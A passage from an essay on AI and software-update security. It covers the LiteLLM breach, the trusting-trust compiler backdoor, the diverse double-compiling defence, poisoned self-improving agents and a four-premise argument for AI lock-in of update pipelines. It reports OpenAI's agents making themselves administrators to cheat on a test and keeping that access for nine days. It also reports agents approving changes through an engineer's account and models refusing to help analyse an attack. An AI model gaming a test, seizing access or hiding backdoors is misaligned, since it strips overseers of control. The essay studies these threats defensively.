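AI is shortening the time between a patch's release and attacks on the flaw it fixes. LiteLLM (2026) warns that AI agents can turn a public patch into "an immediate blueprint" for an attack before users have time to upgrade. In response, the company set up a private registry that gives organisations fixes for the most severe flaws before their public release. This protects those organisations, but everyone who relies on the public releases waits longer for the same fixes. The private registry is also another update pipeline that someone could hijack.

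A better compromise for most users is to exempt security fixes from the cooldown. The exemption should require a security advisory that someone other than the publisher has checked, because an attacker with a stolen account can easily call a malicious release a security fix.

Broad exemptions can defeat another safeguard, pnpm's option to refuse a version whose record of origin is weaker than that of an earlier version. In Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction, this rule would have caught 17 of the 41 malicious releases, including all five that could have outlasted a one-day cooldown. But it also blocks version 6.3.1 of semver, a security fix that a maintainer published by hand, and he found 994 code repositories that exempt that version by name. This is safe because it admits only one known release. Another 290 exempt whole packages, which also admits future releases. Someone who exempted all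 of axios to let through the maintainers' version 0.30.3 would also have let through the attackers' 0.30.4.

Santos-Grueiro's data support a cooldown of one to three days for ordinary updates. Extending it from three days to seven would have stopped no more of the releases with known removal times, but would give attackers four more days to exploit flaws that a newer version had already fixed. Two of the ten attacks Woodruff examined lasted longer than a week, so projects that can get urgent fixes separately may reasonably choose to wait longer.

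### The key that LiteLLM did not revoke

The LiteLLM attack shows how a single overlooked key can undo a recovery. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to May 27, 2026, when LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal platform for AI agents. The company soon noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key.

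The agents on that platform only needed to propose code changes, but LiteLLM had given the platform a GitHub token belonging to the owner of its GitHub organisation. On October 10, 136 days after the leak, an attacker used the master key to get into the platform and take that token. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that the attacker stole two engineers' tokens the same evening and, minutes later, deleted the records of the workflows used to steal them.

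On October 21 the attacker tried to make LiteLLM's release system build from a lookalike repository. LiteLLM's approval rules blocked the first attempt, so the attacker switched them off with the owner's token. A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to speed up releases, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens. As with threshold signing, requiring two approvals does not help if one attacker holds both credentials. Wang adds that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the stricter rule anyway.

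The malicious version appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC, or 4:40 a.m. in California. An outside researcher reported it 26 minutes later. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00, and PyPI blocked it at 13:23. Copies remained available on Docker Hub, a separate store, for almost another hour while LiteLLM woke the people who had access to it. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious package, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials. A one-day cooldown before installing new releases would have kept this one off users' machines.

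The attacker had controlled all of LiteLLM's repositories for more than ten days before publishing anything malicious on PyPI. The earlier theft went unnoticed until that release exposed the attacker. Somebody who wanted lasting control could have kept the owner's token and published nothing.

This was LiteLLM's second compromise of the year. After attackers published malicious versions in March, the company built a new release pipeline with isolated environments and stronger checks, according to its *Security Update*. Those protections could not stop an intruder with owner access, because an owner could change them.

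Cline and Grafana Labs had also each left an exposed credential active. StepSecurity found that an account whose credentials attackers had used against PyPI on May 19, 2026 was involved in another incident in early June. This suggests, but does not prove, that the account's owners had not fully secured it. Such mistakes are easy to make in a large clean-up. If a company has to revoke 50 credentials and has an independent 1% chance of missing each one, it has about a 40% chance of leaving at least one active.

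LiteLLM, like Cline, could have caught its mistake by testing the exposed credential. That check would not have helped Grafana Labs, which did not realise that one of its credentials needed replacing. In October, LiteLLM stopped trying to work out which credentials were safe. It removed every member of its GitHub organisation except one account it was confident the attacker had not touched, and began revoking every token for its internal systems and outside suppliers. On October 23, it also replaced the key that signs its software images. By November 15, it had switched to signing without a stored key, so there was no long-lived signing key for an intruder to steal.

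## Could control of updates become permanent?

In every incident described so far, people regained control, sometimes within hours and sometimes after months. Anyone who argues that an AI system could control updates permanently has to explain what would be different the next time. The argument has four premises:

1. An AI system gains release authority over a large share of the machines that people depend on.
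2. It uses that authority to change who may control those machines.
3. It stays unnoticed, or becomes indispensable, until the change is complete.
4. It leaves people no affordable way back.

If all four premises are true, lock-in follows by definition, so any disagreement has to be about the premises. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) trace several routes from AI failures to permanent human disempowerment. They argue that each step needs its own evidence, because evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole route.

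### Which premises the evidence supports

Companies already control software releases on the scale the argument requires. CrowdStrike's faulty file reached 8.5 million machines in 78 minutes, and Microsoft's monthly updates reach far more. AI systems hold some of this control. Claude writes about 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, and agents at Bashi approved changes through an engineer's account. But no AI system in these examples controlled releases for millions of machines.

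The evidence is strongest for the premise about changing who is allowed to control the machines. An ordinary update can replace keys and accounts. The SolarWinds intruders added credentials that worked without their backdoor, and OpenAI's agents made themselves administrators, but neither group removed the owners' access.

An AI could also realistically go unnoticed. The Orion backdoor lasted 263 days, and OpenAI's agents kept their administrator access for nine days without trying hard to hide it.

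No known incident has left people without an affordable way to regain control. Blocking recovery would also conflict with staying unnoticed, because an intruder who stays hidden has to leave the owners able to rebuild their systems, as in the SolarWinds case. Lock-in would be more plausible if a hidden change could survive the rebuilding, which computer scientists have known for decades is possible.

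### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described such a change in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He began with the fact that the compiler for the C programming language is itself written in C, so building a new version requires running an old one.

A compiler can contain information that is missing from its source code. Thompson's example was "\v", which C programmers type to produce a vertical tab character. At first, a programmer has to write in the compiler's source that "\v" means character number 11. Once that compiler has been built, the programmer can replace the 11 in the source with "\v". Each later version gets the number from the compiler that built it.

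Thompson hid a backdoor in the same way:

1. He changed the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password that he knew.
2. He added another change, which recognised when the compiler was compiling itself and put both changes into the new version.
3. He built this source with the normal compiler and installed the result as the official one.
4. He removed both changes from the source.

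After that, someone could read every line of source code for the compiler and the login program without finding anything wrong. If they rebuilt both from this clean source, the installed compiler would insert the backdoor again. Thompson's moral was, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He said he could have used any program that handles other programs, or even the microcode inside a processor, where a backdoor would be almost impossible to detect.

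The SolarWinds intruders had to keep a tool running on the build server, and once they removed the backdoor code, later versions of Orion were clean. Thompson's backdoor needed only the compiler that people would use to rebuild.

Thompson also tried his self-copying compiler on real users. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* relays Thompson's recollection that a bug made the compiler grow by one byte with each rebuild. The users noticed and experimented until they broke the self-copying part, though Thompson was not sure they ever understood what it was. The compiler never left the organisation. A more careful attacker would avoid the size bug, since it is easy to check that a rebuilt compiler has the same size.

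Criminals have used simpler versions of the self-copying compiler attack. In 2015, attackers persuaded app developers to use a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's tool for building apps, and FireEye estimated that the counterfeit put malicious code into more than 4,000 apps. The counterfeit did not copy itself into new compilers, so developers could remove the malicious code by installing Apple's own copy of Xcode and rebuilding their apps.

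### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler, a computer scientist, developed a defence against Thompson's attack, which people had presumed for years that nobody could counter. His method, which he calls diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler to check the first. He developed it from a short suggestion by Henry Spencer, published it in 2005 and gave a formal proof in his 2009 dissertation.

Suppose a team suspects a compiler, A. They have A as machine code, and they have the source code, s, from which somebody supposedly built it. They also have an unrelated compiler, T. Let c(s, X) stand for the machine code that compiler X produces from s. In the simplest case, where A is supposed to have compiled itself, the test goes like this:

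1. Compile s with A. The result, c(s, A), should be identical to A. This confirms that the team has the right source and settings, but Thompson's compiler would pass it.
2. Compile s with T. Call the result B, so B = c(s, T). B will not look like A, because A and T translate programs into machine code differently.
3. Compile s again, this time with B, to get c(s, B).
4. Compare c(s, B) with A, bit for bit.

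If A is a faithful translation of s, then A and B are two translations of the same source. They may run at different speeds, but they must produce the same output when they compile s. The first step showed that A produces an exact copy of itself, so B must also produce an exact copy of A. If A contains a hidden backdoor, T is unlikely to have put the same one into B, so c(s, B) should lack it and the comparison should fail.

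Wheeler's test closes the gap in SolarWinds' comparison of three builds, which could fail if all three used the same tampered compiler. To pass the test, an attacker must have tampered with T as well. The defenders choose T, can do so after the attack, and can repeat the test with other compilers.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- T contains nothing that would affect this particular test. It can be slow, or even malicious in other ways.
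- T can handle the programming language in which s is written.
- The compiler that s describes is deterministic, meaning that it always produces the same output from the same input.
- The team can trust the machines it uses for the test, its copies of A and s, and the program that compares the results.

Even when the test succeeds, it shows only that the source matches the machine code, so someone still has to read the source. In 2016, Microsoft's Visual Studio was found to be quietly adding code to programs to report on their use. Wheeler gives this as an example of something his test would not normally detect.

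Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers. They included the widely used GCC and a small compiler he knew to be corrupted, which failed the test as it should. Other developers later applied the method to GNU Mes, a compiler meant as a starting point for rebuilding a whole operating system from source. They used three Linux distributions with three versions of GCC and got identical results each time. Wheeler welcomed this but thought it raised confidence only somewhat, because the three systems shared a compiler family and many other components.

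Diverse double-compiling requires a second compiler, which used to be expensive. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 AI agents wrote one from scratch for about $20,000. It has 100,000 lines of code and can build the Linux kernel. This makes the technique affordable for many more people, but a compiler written by Claude is a poor check on another compiler Claude wrote.

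### When AI systems build their successors

Thompson's backdoor survived because each compiler built the next one. AI coding agents are beginning to help build their successors in a similar way. Roesner and Kohno note in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) that Claude Code writes much of the code for its own later versions, although people review it.

Roesner and Kohno tested three experimental agents that practise on sets of programming tasks and then rewrite their own instructions and tools. They gave the agents malicious practice tasks and checked whether later versions wrote insecure code when given ordinary work. Some did, even though the attacker controlled only the practice tasks. The flaw often persisted after an agent later practised on harmless tasks.

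The attack was much less reliable than Thompson's, and its success depended on the model, the kind of flaw and the way the agent improved itself. One of the three agents wrote insecure code only after the researchers had changed its internal instructions, which a real attacker could not have done. The underlying models also stayed the same, so the changes were in instructions and tools that a person could read. A harmful habit inside a model would be harder to find and could survive a rebuild of everything around it. OpenAI rebuilt its package repository in July 2026 but left its research model unchanged, and agents set up a new message board within days.

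Diverse double-compiling can't check the code that AI systems write, because it requires a single correct output. Two honest AI models asked to write the same text editor will produce different programs, and so will one model asked twice, so a mismatch isn't evidence of tampering. The method still works for the next step, turning source code into machine code. A company can therefore let AI write the source and keep this check, as long as an ordinary, deterministic compiler builds it and no AI system alters the machine code directly.

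Training a new AI model is harder to verify. In principle, a company could repeat the training on separate machines and compare the results, but this would roughly double the cost. And if the old model had written some of the training data, both new models could learn the same harmful habit from it, just as two compilers will both translate the same malicious source code.

### Lasting institutions and people who seize power

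Thompson's attack shows how hidden access could outlast a rebuild. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, considers a much longer timescale. The paper, which the research organisation Forethought dates to October 2022, argues that artificial general intelligence (AI that could do the full range of human intellectual work) would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue fixed goals for millions of years.

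Human institutions drift because their members die and later generations disagree about what the founders wanted. An institution run by AI systems could store its goals as data, keep many copies and use error correction to repair any damage. It could also compare its current AI systems with stored originals and replace any that had changed. An update pipeline would be a natural way to do this. But this argument is about how long control could last once an institution is strong enough to defend itself. It does not show that anyone could gain that control by taking over software updates.

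In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Tom Davidson of Forethought discusses three ways a few people might use AI to seize power. AI systems could be openly loyal to one leader or secretly loyal to someone, or a small group could have exclusive access to the most capable systems. The episode gives an estimate of a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup over 30 years, or about 0.35% a year if the risk is constant. This estimate is a judgement, and it covers all AI-enabled coups, not just those that use software updates.

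Today, a person who wants to send a hostile update usually needs programmers, reviewers and key holders to cooperate or at least stay silent, and any of them could refuse or warn others. If AI systems loyal to one person did all these jobs, that person would need far fewer accomplices. Secret loyalty is especially similar to Thompson's attack because an AI system that helped train its successor could try to pass the loyalty on. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends auditing AI systems for secret loyalties and securing the pipelines that train them.

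Human backing would also make recovery harder. An AI system that controls only software cannot stop a technician from walking up to a machine with a clean disk. A government that wanted to keep the system in place could forbid this and arrest anyone who tried.

### Whether an AI system would try

The 2026 incidents give little reason to think that current AI systems seek lasting control. Anthropic found no evidence that its models had pursued a goal beyond their assigned task. OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on a test, and they never locked the staff out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that loss of control requires a system that is able to undermine human control and also tends to use that ability against people's intentions.

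This is a good objection to the claim that an AI system would soon seize an update pipeline for its own purposes. It is weaker against the other ways of losing control, because a hijacker or an ambitious leader could give the system that goal. The International AI Safety Report notes that someone might direct an AI system to undermine control out of malice, or because they believed people should have less control over AI. A system also doesn't need to want power for its own sake. OpenAI's agents became administrators because that helped them cheat, and an agent with a longer task might find it useful to keep such access.

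### Diverse systems and rival vendors

Differences between systems have repeatedly limited the damage from compromised updates. NotPetya did not infect Maersk's mainframes or Linux machines, and the XZ backdoor did not work on Arch or Gentoo. To control most of the world's machines, an AI system would probably have to take over several update pipelines, and a mistake in any one of them could expose the whole operation.

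Systems that look different often share components. Many Linux distributions include the XZ compression software, and the three distributions that built GNU Mes shared many other components as well. A count of independent systems should therefore be based on the number of separate sources for their shared components rather than the number of brands.

The problem extends to hardware. Wheeler cites researchers who showed in 2016 that a single employee at a chip factory could plant a malicious circuit. Checking a chip is harder than checking software, because no simple test shows whether two chips are identical. One partial answer is a Linux computer that Gabriel Somlo built on a programmable chip, using an openly published processor design. In 2020 it ran at about 65 MHz, a small fraction of a modern laptop's speed and too slow for most work, but such a machine could be useful for checking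 the compilers that others rely on.

Rival vendors offer another way out. A working draft on AI security policy from Educated Guesswork (2026) argues that because anyone who uses an AI model has to trust its provider, it is critical to have several trusted providers, including some whose models people can run on their own machines. Hugging Face needed such a model when commercial ones refused to help it analyse the attack by OpenAI's agents. Competition is most useful before a takeover, because once a machine accepts only the controller's key, a rival cannot update it remotely.

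### Rebuilding machines by hand

People can in principle recover as long as they can physically reach their machines and have clean software to install. But they may not be able to do it faster than the controller can undo their work.

If an AI system controlled ten million machines, 10,000 technicians could reinstall them all in about 63 days. At half an hour per machine, each technician would restore 16 in an eight-hour day, for a total of 160,000 a day.

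Some restored machines might fall back under hostile control, perhaps because they share a network with machines that technicians haven't reached yet. If 1% of the restored machines fall back each day, the job takes about 98 days. If 5% do, the technicians never finish, because once they have 3.2 million clean machines, they lose 160,000 a day, as many as they restore.

The obvious defence is to disconnect everything first, as CISA told federal agencies to do after the SolarWinds attack. Those agencies had to stay offline for three to five days. Hospitals, banks and power companies might not manage 63 days offline, particularly if technicians needed working phones and fuel to reach the machines.

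Machines that were offline from the start could help with rebuilding, as one domain controller did at Maersk. An organisation with enough of these machines, and enough people who know how to use them, would not be locked in.

### Why cutting off updates is dangerous

People who suspected a hostile update could refuse further updates, but their machines would then also stop getting security patches. In a discussion of AI-driven worms on Schneier on Security (2026), a reader pointed out that a patch for the flaw NotPetya exploited had been available for months before the attack.

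To estimate the risk roughly, suppose attackers find a new way into a certain kind of machine once every three months on average, at random times. An unpatched machine then has a 72% chance of lasting a month before attackers find a new way in, but only a 2% chance of lasting a year. If AI tripled the rate of discovery, the chance of lasting a month would fall to 37%.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division has announced an AI agent that continuously finds software flaws and helps fix them, because models such as Claude Mythos let both attackers and defenders work faster. The more an organisation depends on such an agent, the harder the agent will be to switch off.

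The owners of a compromised system could therefore have to choose between staying connected, which lets the controller change their machines, and disconnecting, which may let other attackers in. If the controller kept supplying good patches, most users would have no reason to leave. US agencies faced a much milder version of this choice after the SolarWinds attack, when CISA allowed them to use Orion again and required them to install its updates within 48 hours.

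An unpatched machine is much safer if it has no network connection, but few machines can do their jobs offline. For the rest, the best way to escape the control of whoever issues the updates is a second source of patches. When ASUS failed to add the new DNS root key to its router software, an independent version of the software already had it. A second source works only if somebody else has the source code, understands it and can get the machine to accept their version.

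### Lock-in without hostility

People could also become unable to remove an AI system that has never deceived them or taken anything from them. Imagine a company whose AI system has maintained its software for ten years. The company holds every root key and could revoke the system's credentials in a minute. But the engineers who understood the code have left, and customers need a security patch by next week. The company keeps the system because nobody else can write the patch.

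In this case, people delegate release authority to an AI system. The system has become indispensable, so it does not need to change who is authorised or hide what it is doing. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), AI can become indispensable when people lose skills after relying on it for a long time, or when organisations cut staff because they wrongly assume that AI can replace them. Sienicki and Sienicki add that delegation alone does not permanently disempower people, since they may still have the right to decide, other systems to switch to, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

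Some evidence exists for the early stages. One of Bashi's engineers approved changes without reading every line, and AI can now produce code more cheaply than people can study it. Reading the compiler that Carlini's agents wrote would take a person 500 hours at an illustrative 200 lines an hour. At $100 an hour, that would cost $50,000, two and a half times as much as writing the compiler.

The low cost of writing software with AI may also make lock-in easier to escape. If a team of agents can write a compiler for $20,000, a rival's agents can probably learn to maintain an unfamiliar program, or replace it. Companies would then depend on AI in general rather than on one system. Switching systems would not protect them, however, if every capable model had the same flaw, or if a few companies controlled all of those models.

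This kind of lock-in starts out much like commercial lock-in, because the owner still decides whose updates the machines accept and can pay to leave. The cost of leaving may become prohibitive too gradually for anyone to notice. A company could check whether it can still leave by preparing and releasing a small security fix once a year without its usual AI system, using its own staff or another vendor's model. If this takes longer than attackers need to exploit a published flaw, the company cannot safely switch the system off, even though it holds all the keys.
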